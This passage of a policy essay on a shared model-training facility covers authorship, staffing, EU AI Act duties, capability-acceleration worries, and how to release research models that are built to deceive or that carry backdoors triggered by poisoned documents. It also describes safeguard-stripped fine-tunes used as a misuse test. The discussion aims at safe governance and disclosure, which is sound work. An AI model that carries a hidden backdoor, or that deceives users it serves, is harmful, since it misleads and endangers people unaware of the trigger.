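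A shared run could produce two kinds of paper. The engineers and payload designers would write one about the run itself, stating what each person contributed. Each payload team would then publish its own results under its members' names and cite the paper on the run. An engineer who changed the design of an experiment would join that team's paper, but running the machines would not make someone an author of all ten payload papers. Stanford Data Science does something similar for its Marlowe cluster, asking users to cite a reference document with five named authors.

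Citations to a paper about a shared run may not be enough for an academic career, because hiring committees usually look for a researcher's own ideas. A nonprofit employer can avoid this problem. Gonzalo Benegas, who left academia for Open Athena, says in *Meet Our Team* (Bushwick, 2026) that his group can share results sooner because peer-reviewed papers are not its main goal. He had also wanted to work on models that need more computing and larger teams than academia could offer him.

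The facility should therefore hire permanent staff to operate the runs rather than rely on doctoral students, who would spend a year monitoring loss curves and still have a thesis to produce. It could give each operator their own branch in every round, much as NASA gave observing time to the people who built the Webb telescope's instruments.

Payload teams will also want some protection from faster groups. Teams using Webb commonly get twelve months of exclusive use, but that would be far too long for a model that may already be a year behind. A better compromise might be to release the weights at once and hold back the lists of inserted and omitted texts for three months. Others could study the model immediately but could not repeat a team's comparison until the lists appeared. Poisoned documents would have to be an exception, because anyone who downloads a model needs to know that it contains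 a backdoor.

### Releasing models that misbehave on purpose

A shared run could produce models that deceive people more readily than usual, and nobody can recall weights after release. How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. Thinking Machines made this comparison before releasing the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, then tested whether they gave more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The copies did not, so the company went ahead with the release.

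Most of a shared facility's models would pass the same test easily. The think tank CFG reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would have little reason to choose a 7-billion-parameter research model that picks the wrong option in a questionnaire.

Backdoors are a different kind of hazard because they can harm users who don't know about them. A student might fine-tune the model, rename it and put it in an app without telling the app's users about the backdoor. The facility could allow only backdoors that produce a harmless response, such as gibberish, and it could publish the trigger with the weights and put a warning in the model's name. If a team wants auditors to search for an unknown trigger, the facility should keep that model on its own machines until the search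 is over.

Others have already proposed this kind of staged access. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored use through an API, which lets people query a model without having its weights. The developer can then add hosted fine-tuning and let vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals before deciding whether to release it. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, recommended a similar service for the National AI Research Resource before that resource existed. Researchers would have easy access to most models but need to apply for the ones easiest to misuse, and the service could limit what they asked those models to do or how they changed them.

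But somebody has to run the service and vet applicants, which could take up all of a small facility's staff time. Open release should be the default, with hosting reserved for the few models that need it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends letting a risk assessment determine how openly a developer releases a model, but finds no commonly adopted standard for doing so. The committee would have to write its own standard and should apply it before training, because a team that already has a striking result will find it hard to accept that nobody else may have the model.

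### The worry about speeding up capabilities

Even a facility that released nothing dangerous would spread knowledge of how to train models well, which some people in AI safety would count as a harm. Many employees of frontier AI companies also worry about the pace of progress. In July 2026, 1,324 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026).

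Open laboratories do publish important improvements. According to Hall, Marin's first large mixture-of-experts recipe was 3.6 times as fast in practice as the recipe it replaced, and 6.7 times as fast in theory. A shared facility with ambitious engineers might produce similar gains and give them to everyone.

The main reply is that frontier companies would learn little from a shared run. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates that open groups reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory has it, and predicts that the best open models will fall further behind. Groups well behind the frontier could learn more, but they can already read Marin's and Ai2's recipes.

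A facility could also limit its contribution by adopting improvements only after others had published them. This would do little harm to its experiments, which need a stable recipe more than a fast one. The reply is less convincing about staff, because an engineer could learn to run large training jobs at a charity's expense and join a frontier company the following year, and no rule about releases would prevent that. The effect is small with a staff of two to four, but it would grow if governments built facilities on the scale that Konwinski wants.

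### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even from outside Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The table applies them to the runs considered here, assuming each model is on the European market.

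| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²¹ | None of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | None of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 30 billion parameters | 4.3 × 10²³ | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; without a free and open-source licence, also technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model |
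| Marin's 535 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | The same as for 30 billion |
| Any model above the higher threshold | More than 10²⁵ | All of the above whatever the licence, plus notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack |

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model, so a trunk and its branches might count together. Even so, a 6.9-billion-parameter trunk with twenty branches would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. An unusually capable model below that threshold can still count as general-purpose, and this exception may matter more as training becomes more efficient.

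The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research (*Recital 25*), but it is uncertain whether a publicly released model would qualify. Apollo Research reads the exemption as narrow. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and anyone could then build the model into a product. But the legal definition requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity, whether or not the model is free.

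*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says that many researchers who develop general-purpose models for science fall entirely outside the EU AI Act, while *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) says that academic work may fall within it. A university facility that published everything for other scientists would probably have a good case for exemption. The case would be weaker if the facility had a company as a partner.

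It may be simplest to comply anyway, since an open project has already done most of the work that compliance requires. Held describes a public registry of the 152 datasets behind Marin's largest run, and this registry would supply much of the required summary. The copyright policy could affect the choice of payloads, because it has to respect publishers who have reserved their rights against text mining. A memorisation experiment could avoid this issue by using out-of-copyright books like the ones in Apertus.

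The Commission does not regard a research-only licence as open-source, even if a facility chooses it as a precaution because a model behaves oddly. A facility that used one for a 30-billion-parameter model would have to produce the extra documentation and, if it were outside the EU, appoint a representative there. With an open-source licence, it could still check who was downloading the model, as long as the checks did not discriminate unfairly.

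The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information three weeks later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that amendments in July expanded the office's enforcement role.

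When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, so the organisation running the facility would normally be responsible for all the payloads. This is another reason to give its engineer and safety reviewer a veto. An outside group that later trains the model further becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a branch of 50 billion tokens from a 500-billion-token trunk uses a tenth, so an outside group that did this would not become responsible for the new version.
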